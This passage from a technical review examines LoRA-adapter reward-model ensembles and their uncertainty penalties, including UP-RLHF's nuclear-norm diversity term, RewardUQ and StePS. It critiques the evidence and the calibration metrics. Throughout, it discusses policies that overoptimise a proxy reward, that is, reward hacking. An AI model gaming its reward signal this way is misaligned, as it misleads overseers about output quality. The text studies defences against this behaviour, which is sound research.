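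| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Output layers | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

In the third version of the paper, the table's first row gives results for PPO with separate models, although that experiment was impossible according to the text. The paper includes no explanation for the contradiction. The row could be a mislabelled result for a single reward model, which the table otherwise lacks, or it could come from best-of-n sampling. Until there is an explanation, the row is not usable evidence that adapters do better than separate models under PPO.

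The adapter ensemble's lead over the output-layer ensemble is also uncertain. If the ± values are standard errors, as in the plots, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily produce it. If they are standard deviations across five runs, the difference is about twice its standard error, which is borderline for such a small sample. The adapter ensemble led on both turns and on AlpacaEval, but these results come from the same trained policies, so they are not independent confirmations.

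In this comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured response quality but did not track a proxy score against a gold score, so they could not directly observe when or how strongly each policy overoptimised. *UMM-RM* (2025), a later study of reward hacking, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it cites the comparison as showing that adapter ensembles are more effective against reward hacking than output-layer ensembles.

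### Averaging or uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues also tried the lower confidence bound with several coefficients for both the adapter and output-layer ensembles. On AlpacaEval, the results did not differ significantly from those with the mean. The ensembles' advantage over a single reward model may therefore have nothing to do with estimating uncertainty.

Averaging alone can give a considerable advantage. Suppose that gold scores and each member's errors are independent and normally distributed across responses, both with a variance of 1. Best-of-100 sampling then gives the following average gold scores, in standard deviations above the starting policy:

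| Reward used | Variance of the error | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Mean of three, independent errors | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| Mean of three, half of the error variance common | 0.67 | 1.94 |

The mean of three improves the result in both cases, although every response is equally uncertain and a perfect uncertainty penalty would change nothing.

A penalty based on three members is imprecise. Hahami and colleagues note that for normally distributed rewards, the relative error of a variance estimated from $k$ members is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 100% for three. If two responses have the same true uncertainty, their estimated standard deviations will differ by more than a factor of two 40% of the time with three members and about 9% of the time with eight.

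Such errors add noise to the penalised score. In the example with independent errors, subtracting one estimated standard deviation raises the variance of the score's error from 0.33 to 0.55. The penalty helps only if it tracks real differences in uncertainty well enough to outweigh this added noise.

Disagreement between reward models may carry little information about quality when the responses are ordinary. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model. The correlation between their disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 for responses from the starting policy, but −0.70 for unusual responses that another model generated to produce high disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, all the candidates come from the starting policy, so a penalty on disagreement would have had little useful information in the experiments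 of Zhang and colleagues.

PPO can move the policy further from its starting point, where an uncertainty penalty should be more useful. One possible reason for a lack of benefit is that a strong KL penalty already keeps the policy close to that point. In the formula of Hahami and colleagues, the best reward to optimise under a normal distribution is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the KL penalty coefficient, so the correction is negligible when $\lambda$ is large.

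With the coefficient of 0.02 that Zhang and colleagues used, however, the variance would have a weight of 25, so a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower the reward by 1. A strong KL penalty is therefore an unlikely explanation, although this depends on the scale of the rewards. Hahami and colleagues use one coefficient for both caution about the reward and distance from the starting policy, but only for simplicity.

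The adapters' disagreement could thus be uninformative, too noisy with three adapters, or informative only on responses that the experiments did not include. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the uncertainty directly. *RewardUQ* also criticizes Zhang and colleagues for examining only downstream performance.

### Adapter ensembles in later work

The plain adapter ensembles in *RewardUQ* have eight members, each with its own output layer and rank-16 adapter, on language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Training uses two penalties. One keeps the members' weights close to their different random starting values, to preserve diversity. The other, from Eisenstein and colleagues, applies to the sum of the rewards for the two responses in each comparison. The main training dataset, UltraFeedback, contains about 62,000 comparisons.

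For each response, RewardUQ computes an interval around the mean reward, with a width proportional to the members' standard deviation. It counts a comparison as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The main score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

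A method scores well if it is often confident when right and rarely confident when wrong. For instance, if 40 of 80 correct predictions and 4 of 20 wrong ones are confident, the score is 0.37. If 10 of the wrong predictions were confident, the score would fall to 0.20. The score tests uncertainty more directly than a win rate does, but it also rewards accuracy.

Any remaining offsets between members can make the intervals exaggerate uncertainty about a comparison. For example, three members might give one response rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the other 1, 0 and −1. Every member scores the first response higher by 1, but the intervals of two standard deviations on either side of each mean overlap, so the comparison counts as unconfident.

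The results give some reason to doubt that a first phase of full training is necessary. On ordinary Qwen3 language models, the adapter ensembles scored better than methods that freeze the backbone and train only small networks or a Bayesian output layer on top. Adapters can therefore learn to predict rewards on a backbone with no reward training, at least with these data and settings. The failure that Zhang and colleagues report may have depended on their smaller dataset of human preferences or on their learning rate.

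RewardUQ also tried backbones that had already been fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons, which resembles the first phase of Zhang and colleagues' method on a much larger scale. Accuracy improved, and the methods with fixed features benefited most. The Bayesian output layer had the highest score in most settings. Good reward features thus reduce the advantage of adapters over methods that need less compute, but all the ensemble members share any errors in those features.

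Calibration differed little between methods. In the main comparison, with backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error stayed below 0.1. A second measure, which checks whether observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds, stayed below 0.01. These values were low partly because RewardUQ chose training settings that met limits on both measures on validation data. Very wide, uninformative bounds would also pass the second test, so these figures do not show that the adapters' disagreement identifies individual errors.

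Other recent work uses reward-model ensembles to decide which data need better labels. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) select a small number of samples, correct their rewards, refine the ensemble on them and retrain the policy. They report better policies without collecting more human preferences, but the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from the quality of the uncertainty estimate and how much from the corrected rewards. RewardUQ classes their method as an adapter ensemble.

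Small networks on a shared backbone are an alternative for this purpose. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes them as a common way to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs, and uses their disagreement to choose training examples for models that score individual reasoning steps. *AERO* (2026) puts 20 small networks on one pretrained encoder. The ensemble labels a comparison when the networks agree and leaves it to a larger reward model when they disagree. One reason to prefer this design is that it needs less computation than an adapter ensemble. RewardUQ tested small networks on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters but stopped at 4 billion for adapter ensembles because of their computational requirements.

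## Training adapters to differ by maximising a nuclear norm

Zhang and colleagues relied on separate training to make their adapters differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) that this may not be enough. They add a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters' weights apart, and then subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the reward during PPO. The subtraction reduced overoptimisation in their experiments. The benefit of the diversity term is much less certain, partly because it acts on weights that already differ greatly when training starts.

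### Uncertainty as a second penalty

Zhai and colleagues consider the usual KL penalty too weak for some bad responses. For a sampled response $y$, the penalty is proportional to $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$. Suppose a poor response has probability $10^{-6}$ under the starting policy $\pi_0$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ under the current policy $\pi$. The logarithm is then −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates the response, the policy learns to produce it more often.

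The bonus doesn't last, because the logarithm rises to 9.2 if the policy's probability reaches 1%. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it is the same whether or not the reward is reliable.

Zhai and colleagues therefore add the reward model's uncertainty $u$, which should be large for responses unlike the preference data. In their method, UP-RLHF, the policy maximises

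$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r(x,y) - \beta_2\,(u(x,y) - \bar u)\big] \;-\; \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the members' rewards, $u$ is their standard deviation, and $\bar u$ is the average of $u$ over all the responses sampled so far. Subtracting $\bar u$ gives a bonus to responses with below-average uncertainty, but doesn't change the order of the responses.

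The squared logarithm cannot be negative, but when the responses come from the current policy, its average gradient is exactly twice that of the ordinary KL divergence. It therefore pulls the policy back in the same direction as the usual penalty, so the new protection must come from $u$.

According to Zhai and colleagues, plain adapter ensembles did not estimate this uncertainty well. They suspect that the members were too alike, because each adapter learns only an update to the same frozen weights. They cite Gleave and Irving, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who found little diversity among fully trained members with the same pretraining. Those findings show that full ensembles have the problem too, but not that adapters have it more severely.

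### The nuclear-norm term

Member $i$ has an adapter $B_iA_i$, where $A_i$ has $r$ rows. Zhai and colleagues stack the matrices $A_1, \dots, A_N$ of all $N$ members vertically into a matrix $A$ with $Nr$ rows. The rank of $A$ is at most $r$ if the members' matrices are identical, and $Nr$ if all the rows are linearly independent.

Rank is a poor target for training, because two rows that differ by a hair are already linearly independent. The nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$ changes continuously. It is the sum of the singular values $s_j$, which describe how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Larger weights would also increase this sum, so the method divides it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

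$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}} \le \sqrt{Nr}.$$

The ratio is largest when all the singular values are equal, which means the rows are perpendicular and equally long. It falls to its minimum of 1 when all the rows lie along a single line.

With two members of rank 1, $A$ has only two rows. If both rows have length 1, the ratio depends on the angle between them:

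| Angle between the rows | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical) | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.22, 0.71 | 1.93 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 180° (opposite) | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Opposite rows get the same ratio as identical ones. This is reasonable because reversing the signs of both $A_i$ and $B_i$ leaves the adapter's effect unchanged.

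The training objective combines the ratio with the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the mean reward:

$$\sum \log \sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_w) - \bar r(x,y_l)\big) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\|A^{(m)}\|_*}{\|A^{(m)}\|_F}.$$

Here $\gamma$ weights the diversity term, and $m$ presumably runs over the weight matrices that have adapters. The expression is an objective to maximise, although Zhai and colleagues call it a loss. Minimising it would train the ensemble to score rejected responses above chosen ones and make the adapters more alike.

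Another equation in the paper averages the adapters' outputs inside each layer. Taken literally, it would produce a single reward and no disagreement. Computing a standard deviation requires a separate reward from each adapter.

Zhai and colleagues do not analyse how the ratio relates to disagreement between rewards. Independent analysis of their formulas raises three doubts: random adapters already come close to the maximum ratio, different weights can give identical rewards, and the preference term barely constrains disagreement between members.

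### Random adapters are already almost orthogonal

LoRA starts with random Gaussian values in every $A_i$, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the input has $n_{\text{in}}$ dimensions and the stacked matrix has far fewer rows than that, the ratio at the start of training is approximately

$$\sqrt{Nr}\left(1 - \frac{Nr}{8\,n_{\text{in}}}\right).$$

For five members of rank 8, the maximum ratio is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$. Random adapters start at 99.9% of this maximum with 4,096 input dimensions and at 99.5% with 1,024. Even at rank 64 with 1,024 dimensions, they start at about 96% of the maximum for that rank. The diversity term can therefore raise the ratio only slightly from its starting value, and can mainly stop training from making the rows more alike.

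The ratio also changes little when that happens. If training gives all 40 rows a common component that accounts for 10% of each row's squared length, while the remaining components stay perpendicular to one another, the ratio falls by only 2%. The common component may still have a large influence on the reward.

The ratio also combines differences between members with differences within each member, so an ensemble of identical members can score higher than one whose members differ. Five identical members of rank 8, each with eight perpendicular rows, have a ratio of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. Five members whose rows are parallel within each member, but perpendicular to those of every other member, have a ratio of only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

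Computing the ratio before and after ordinary training would be an easy check on whether plain adapters become aligned, but Zhai and colleagues do not report these values.

### Different weights, same rewards

Suppose every input to a layer has the form $(t, t)$. One adapter has $A_1 = (1, 0)$ and another has $A_2 = (0, 1)$. The two rows are orthogonal, yet both map every input to $t$. If the adapters have the same $B$, they change the layer's output in the same way. The features inside a language model are not perfectly correlated, but strong correlations would have a similar effect.

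Conversely, two adapters with the same $A$ disagree if one has $B = 1$ and the other $B = -1$. The diversity term does not depend on $B$, so it has the same value for these two members as for two identical ones.

At the start of training, the ratio is almost at its maximum, but every $B_i$ is zero, so the adapters cause no disagreement. Any later disagreement depends on how the $B$ matrices and output layers change, which the diversity term affects only indirectly.

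### A preference term that depends only on the mean

In most ensembles, each member has its own loss and must learn to rank the training pairs itself. The UP-RLHF objective instead applies the Bradley-Terry likelihood to the mean reward $\bar r$. If member $i$'s reward is $r_i = \bar r + e_i$, the deviations $e_i$ sum to zero, so they don't affect the likelihood.

Suppose three members give the preferred response leads of 6, −1 and −2. Two of them rank the pair wrongly, but the mean lead is 1, so the loss is 0.31, the same as if all three had given it a lead of 1. If each member had a separate loss, the average would be 1.15, and the two wrong members would receive the strongest corrections.

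In a simple case, the members share fixed features and differ only in their output layers. Training on the likelihood of the mean then gives every output layer the same gradient, so the differences between the layers stay at their random starting values however many comparisons the ensemble learns from. The resulting disagreement isn't epistemic uncertainty, because more data does not reduce it.

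The gradients are more complicated for adapters, since each member's gradient also depends on its own $A_i$ and $B_i$. But the likelihood still doesn't penalise members for disagreeing on a training pair, provided that their mean is right. This matters because the diversity term, which encourages disagreement, is useful only if the labels constrain members to agree on familiar responses but not on unfamiliar ones.

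UP-RLHF also computes $u$ from the raw rewards, so the ensemble members' arbitrary constants for each prompt affect the penalty. Subtracting the overall average $\bar u$ does not remove this effect.

The size of $u$ also depends on $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the amount of data. Hahami and colleagues suggest that freely tuning the coefficient of an uncertainty penalty may compensate for errors in the size of the estimate. Tuning $\beta_2$ could do the same for UP-RLHF, but it could not correct an estimate that is large for the wrong responses.

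### Accuracy and the reported calibration error

The experiments cover two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the policy was OPT-1.3B and the reward model had about 350 million parameters. The 6-billion-parameter gold model that scored the results also relabelled all the preference pairs, so the labels matched its preferences exactly. For helpful conversation, the policy and reward model both used Llama2-7B, and the labels came from people. The gold model for this task had only 3 billion parameters, but its training data included a second preference dataset.

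The adapter ensembles had five members. Zhai and colleagues report the following results on held-out pairs, using the name OPT-330M for the smaller reward model:

| Backbone | Reward model | Accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-330M | Full fine-tuning | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT-330M | Plain adapter ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT-330M | Diverse adapter ensemble | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.685 | 0.515 |
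| Llama2-7B | Plain adapter ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | Diverse adapter ensemble | 0.720 | 0.485 |

The diversity term made no difference to accuracy on OPT-330M and raised it by one point on Llama2-7B, but the results have no error bars. If the test set had 2,000 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about one point.

The fully fine-tuned reward model appears to be a single model, so its lower accuracy on Llama2-7B may reflect the benefit the adapter ensemble gets from averaging five members. The comparison includes no ensemble of fully fine-tuned models, so it does not test the claim that adapters are more alike than separately trained models.

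The expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to measure how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. Zhai and colleagues sort the pairs into 15 bins by reward difference, $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. In each bin, they compare the average predicted probability that $y_w$ wins with the accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive $\Delta$.

The problem is that $\Delta$ already determines whether a prediction is correct, so the accuracy is 1 in every bin with only positive differences and 0 in every bin with only negative differences. A correct prediction with $\Delta = 2$ has a predicted probability of 0.88, and a wrong prediction with $\Delta = -2$ has a predicted probability of 0.12, so each contributes a gap of 0.12.

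The result therefore measures confidence, justified or not. Apart from the bin that contains zero, it does not depend on how many predictions are correct, so a model that was extremely confident and often wrong would get an excellent score. A proper calculation would group predictions by the probability the model assigns to its preferred response, then check how often people chose that response.

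The reported values do not fit the stated definition either. With the correct probability formula, this calculation cannot give more than 0.5, yet the fully fine-tuned Llama2-7B model has a value of 0.515. The second line of the printed formula reverses the sign of the reward difference. If the code contained the same mistake, the values could fall above or below 0.5, but they still wouldn't measure calibration.

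The values are also implausible as ordinary calibration errors. A reward model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.20 if it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.5, and 0.29 if it gave every prediction 0.99. Sorting by the absolute reward difference does not explain values near 0.5 either, because with the paper's formulas and 70% accuracy, it would give an ECE of at most 0.20 as long as no bin had an accuracy below one half.

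Before any sorting takes place, Zhai and colleagues rescale the reward differences so that the largest one in the test set corresponds to a probability of 0.99. This discards the scale the model learned, which determines whether its probabilities are too high or too low. It also means that one unusual pair can change the probabilities of all the others. The ECE figures are therefore not evidence for or against the diversity term.

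### Uncertainty and gold reward during PPO

Zhai and colleagues also found evidence for the diversity term by tracking uncertainty as a policy moves away from its starting point. They trained one policy with the plain ensemble and another with the diverse ensemble, both without an uncertainty penalty. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose rapidly between a KL divergence of 0 and 50, which made it hard to distinguish responses with high gold rewards from those of overoptimised policies, at a KL divergence of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty increased gradually over the whole range.

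A gradual rise is preferable if the plain ensemble's uncertainty levels off too early, because a penalty that is equally large at 50 and 100 does nothing to keep the policy at 50. But members that are too alike should disagree too little, not show a rapid early rise in uncertainty, so the curves do not clearly support the method's premise that the plain ensemble's members are too alike.

The two ensembles also scored different responses, because a separate policy was trained against each. At the same KL divergence, one policy may have produced worse text. Scoring one fixed set of responses with both ensembles would remove this difference, and the rank correlation between each ensemble's $u$ and its error against the gold model would then show which estimate was better. KL divergence is an imperfect substitute for error, since a policy can move far from where it started and still improve.

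The test of the penalty itself is more convincing. On the summarisation task, Zhai and colleagues trained policies with the diverse ensemble's mean reward and with its penalised reward, using four random seeds. With the mean reward, the policies clearly overoptimised despite the diversity term. With the penalty, the uncertainty stayed within a limited range and the gold score did not decline. The penalised policies had lower proxy scores but higher gold scores.

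Both versions use the same five adapters, so this comparison separates the effect of the penalty from the benefit of averaging. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty made no significant difference, perhaps because their policies did not move far enough for the mean reward to fail.

But the diversity term may not be responsible for the improvement, because Zhai and colleagues do not report a run that penalises the disagreement of a plain adapter ensemble. If such a run did equally well, the nuclear norm would be unnecessary. Showing how close the adapters come to separately trained models would also require a run with a penalised full ensemble.

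UP-RLHF also reached higher gold scores than standard RLHF on both tasks. On summarisation its KL divergence was lower, so the improvement did not come from moving further from the starting policy. Standard RLHF used a fully fine-tuned reward model, apparently only one, so the comparison does not separate the effects of adapters, averaging, diversity and the penalty. The Llama2-7B plots include no mention of repeated seeds.

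Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too cautious, particularly for good responses close to the training data. It discourages unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. For example, with $\beta_2 = 1$, a response with a mean reward of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 1.0 ranks below one with a mean of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, even if the first is better. They also note that computing the nuclear norm slows training. Because every adapter uses the same backbone, agreement between members can still hide an error they all make.

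### Repulsion between adapters

Later methods apply pressure towards diversity in other ways. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold*, use Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several members together and makes them repel one another. If $\theta_i$ contains all the adapter weights of member $i$ and $L$ is the average training loss, the basic method moves member $j$ in the direction

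$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\beta\,\kappa(\theta_i,\theta_j)\,\nabla L(\theta_i) + \nabla_{\theta_i}\kappa(\theta_i,\theta_j)\Big], \qquad \kappa(\theta_i,\theta_j) = e^{-\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2/h}.$$

The terms with $\nabla L$ reduce the training loss, using the member's own gradient and those of its neighbours. The gradients of $\kappa$ push member $j$ away from the others. The width $h$ adapts during training so that two members at the median distance have $\kappa = 1/N$. With four members, the gradient of a neighbour at that distance has a quarter of the weight of the member's own.

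Unlike UP-RLHF, this method computes a separate loss for each member, so one member's error cannot cancel another's. The theory also links the spread of the members to a probability distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$. This distribution is an ordinary Bayesian posterior with a flat prior only if $\beta$ equals the number of training examples. If $\beta$ is smaller, the members spread further apart than they would under that posterior.

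Tran and colleagues' version, StePS, writes each adapter as $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ each have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is diagonal. This constraint applies within each member, while repulsion keeps different members apart. Tran and colleagues tested four members on six multiple-choice tasks with Llama2-7B. To test the methods under a change in the data, they also trained on one of the tasks and tested on four other sets of questions. The table averages their results over tasks, with ECE in percentage points.

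| Ensemble of four adapters | Accuracy, six tasks | ECE, six tasks | ECE, four shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no repulsion | 80.1% | 16.0 | 23.7 |
| LoRA, repulsion | 80.1% | 13.0 | 24.6 |
| Perpendicular columns, no repulsion | 80.3% | 15.7 | 22.5 |
| Perpendicular columns, repulsion (StePS) | 80.6% | 11.3 | 20.7 |

Repulsion improved calibration on the original tasks with little change in accuracy. On the shifted tests, which are more relevant to a reward model under optimisation, it helped StePS slightly and did not help ordinary LoRA. Two of those tests had only about 100 questions each, so small differences are unreliable. On one task, accuracy rose with the number of members, but the ECE began to worsen again from six members onwards.

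The lower ECE does not necessarily mean that disagreement tracked errors better. On one task, a single LoRA model was highly overconfident, with an accuracy of 71% and an ECE of 28 points, so almost any method that lowered its confidence would have improved its calibration. Tran and colleagues did not test reward models or optimise a policy.

Repulsion in weight space could also separate two members that compute exactly the same reward, because reversing the signs of both $U$ and $V$ changes the weights substantially but leaves the adapter $USV^\top$ unchanged. The nuclear norm avoids this problem. Negating a row does not change the norm, so a change of sign does not count as diversity.

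### Disagreement in predictions

Members with different weights can still make similar predictions, and pushing apart the predictions themselves avoids this problem. In *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025) encourage members to agree on the right answer but make different mistakes. For each question, they scale each member's probabilities for the wrong answers into a vector of length 1. The determinant of the matrix of dot products between these vectors is 1 if they are all perpendicular, and 0 if any vector is a linear combination of the others.

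Each member also has its own loss, so the right answer must become likely under every member, not just on average. As in UP-RLHF, the printed formula has a sign problem, because Pham and colleagues want a larger determinant but add it with a positive coefficient to a loss they minimise.

The objective does not work for preference pairs. A pair has only one wrong answer, so after scaling, every member's vector is the number 1. For two or more members, the determinant is then always 0, whatever they predict, so it does not encourage them to differ. Questions with four options have three wrong answers, so the determinant is 0 for any ensemble of more than three members.

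On six multiple-choice tasks with Llama2-7B, the method had an average ECE of 12.3 points and an accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 19.3 points and 77.3% for a plain ensemble. ECE improved slightly more on the three tasks with two options, from 19.7 to 12.3 points. If the vectors contain only the probabilities of the answer options, the determinant cannot have caused that improvement. Other parts of the method may have, since it also adds noise to the adapter weights and computes each gradient after a small step that raises the loss.

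A prediction-based objective for reward models would need another measure of disagreement. It could compare the reward differences that members assign to an unlabelled pair of responses to the same prompt, while also training each member to fit the labelled pairs. It should not compare raw rewards, because members could then satisfy the objective by adding different constants to all their scores.

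### Different data and different starting points

Members can also differ because they are trained on different data. *POETS* uses a Poisson bootstrap, which gives each training example a random whole-number weight for each member. With the usual average weight of 1, about 37% of the examples have zero weight for a given member, and some count more than once. In ensembles of policies, reducing this variation made the members less diverse. Increasing the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 made the members more diverse, and ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best optimisation results.

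Resampling has an advantage over a diversity term if each member has its own loss, because disagreement then depends on the amount of evidence, as epistemic uncertainty should. When many examples support a conclusion, all the members should learn it despite their different samples, but when only a few do, some members' samples may contain none of them. However, bootstrapping did not significantly improve the full reward ensembles of Gleave and Irving, and the benefit in *POETS* concerns the diversity of policies.

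Other methods do not explicitly train the adapters to differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) initialises the adapters independently and treats the trained adapters as approximate samples from a posterior. It uses the variance of their gradients to select training data, giving less weight to examples on which the members still disagree late in training. RewardUQ goes further, with a penalty that keeps members near their different starting weights. This penalty preserves random differences where the labels provide little information, but the labels can still outweigh it elsewhere.

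*ST-LoRA* (2026), a method for segmenting agricultural images, forms its ensemble from copies of the adapter saved during a single training run, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. The copies share most of their training history, so they are probably more alike than adapters trained independently.

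## Adapter ensembles measured against full ensembles on other tasks

On classification tasks, adapter ensembles often match full ensembles in accuracy and calibration. In language modelling, however, adapters on one backbone disagree far less than separately trained models. Most of this evidence concerns the first of the four tests of closeness, the size of the disagreement. There is some indirect evidence on how disagreement grows away from the training data, but none on how well it ranks the adapters' errors. The fourth test, gold reward under a penalty, applies only to reward models.

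### Regularised adapters on multiple-choice questions

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five rank-8 adapters on LLaMA-13b, a 13-billion-parameter language model, and averaged their probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions. They considered an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models impractical at this size, so they compared the adapter ensemble with single adapters and other lightweight ensembles. The study therefore does not directly address any of the four tests.

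Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model overconfident, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep each member close to the pretrained model. The first was a penalty on the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The second was to stop training after one to three passes through the data instead of 20. The third was very strong weight decay on the adapter matrix $B$, which shrinks the matrix at every training step:

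$$B \leftarrow B - \eta\,(g + \lambda B).$$

Here $g$ is the normalised gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. The usual $\lambda$ is 0.01, but Wang and colleagues used values from 100 to 1,000. At their learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the largest value removes 5% of $B$ per step. As $B$ approaches zero, the member's predictions return to those of the pretrained model.

Ensembling usually improved accuracy and calibration, with or without regularisation. Regularisation usually improved calibration further, but stronger settings often reduced accuracy. Strong KL penalties and early stopping could also cancel the benefit of ensembling, because they keep the members' predictions similar. Weight decay was the least prone to this problem.

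The ensembles were most overconfident where training data were scarcest. The ensemble trained on 8,741 common-sense questions was 83% accurate, with an ECE of 0.06. With only 411 training questions on science and mathematics, accuracy was 41% and ECE was 0.40. If overconfidence explains all of that calibration error, average confidence was about 81%. The average negative log-likelihood was 4.04, compared with 1.39 for giving the four answers equal probability. These figures appear to come from adapters without extra regularisation, and strong weight decay prevented such high losses. The science questions are also harder, but a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should have made the ensemble less confident on them.

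Wang and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble was less confident on questions from unfamiliar subjects. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar question receives lower confidence than a random familiar one. In two settings, every method scored around 0.5, which is chance level, or lower. This is indirect evidence on the third test, whether uncertainty grows away from the training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to answer the unfamiliar questions, which would make low confidence inappropriate.

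### Adapters compared with fully fine-tuned networks

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) directly compares adapter ensembles with full ensembles, which Wang and colleagues do not. The members of its full ensembles all start from the same pretrained network, as in the fine-tuning ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues. Each member has a new random output layer, and training updates all its weights. The table gives the change from a single model to an ensemble for both methods.

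| Task and number of members | Accuracy, full training | Accuracy, adapters | ECE, full training | ECE, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs (16) | 76.6 → 79.8% | 79.6 → 82.5% | 0.145 → 0.100 | 0.014 → 0.035 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (16) | 84.1 → 85.8% | 83.2 → 88.0% | 0.139 → 0.105 | 0.085 → 0.037 |
| iNaturalist, species (4) | 42.6 → 49.6% | 47.7 → 49.3% | 0.293 → 0.199 | 0.096 → 0.045 |
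| ESC-50, sounds (8) | 89.6 → 91.3% | 88.0 → 91.1% | 0.039 → 0.027 | 0.043 → 0.021 |
| SST-2, film reviews (8) | 92.5 → 93.2% | 91.6 → 92.7% | 0.064 → 0.047 | 0.059 → 0.038 |

The adapter ensembles had a lower ECE on all five tasks. They were more accurate on two and slightly less accurate on the other three, including SST-2, the only language task.

On CIFAR-100, a single adapter had a lower ECE than an ensemble of 16 fully trained networks, probably because training fewer weights reduces overconfidence. Much of the adapter ensemble's calibration advantage therefore doesn't come from disagreement among its members. Dividing the class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities also nearly removes the difference. The full ensemble's ECE falls to 0.019 with a divisor of 1.6, and the adapter ensemble reaches 0.018 with a divisor of 0.8.

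Mühlematter and colleagues also tested Laplace-LoRA on SST-2. Its ECE was about the same as the adapter ensemble's (0.036 compared with 0.038), but its accuracy was two points lower.

To test out-of-distribution detection, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 and measured whether the networks were less confident on images from two other datasets. AUROC was 0.79 for the full ensemble and 0.82 for the adapter ensemble on CIFAR-10 photographs, and 0.75 and 0.90 on pictures of house numbers. This evidence is more favourable on the third test than Wang and colleagues' results, but it is still indirect. The detection score is the highest class probability, not the disagreement among members, and a single adapter also beat the full ensemble on both datasets.

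The adapter ensemble's advantage may depend on the backbone. On HAM10000, the full ensemble was more accurate than the adapter ensemble with backbones of 5 and 22 million parameters, but less accurate with one of 86 million. Mühlematter and colleagues conclude that adapters benefit from larger backbones. However, size alone may not explain the change, because the largest backbone also divides images into coarser patches, and a single fully trained network with that backbone was five points less accurate than one with the smallest backbone.

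*ST-LoRA* compares adapter ensembles with full ensembles on image segmentation, making both from copies saved during a single training run. Over five random seeds, the adapter ensembles were significantly better calibrated with one of three architectures and about equal with the other two. Their segmentation accuracy was significantly higher with one architecture and significantly lower with another. The full ensemble is a weaker reference here because its members share most of their training.

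### Disagreement in labels, probabilities and weights

Mühlematter and colleagues measured disagreement directly by counting how often two ensemble members chose different labels for the same HAM10000 image. Disagreement was more common among the adapters than among fully trained members. Consistent with this, averaging predictions raised accuracy by 4.8 points for the adapters and 1.7 points for the fully trained members.

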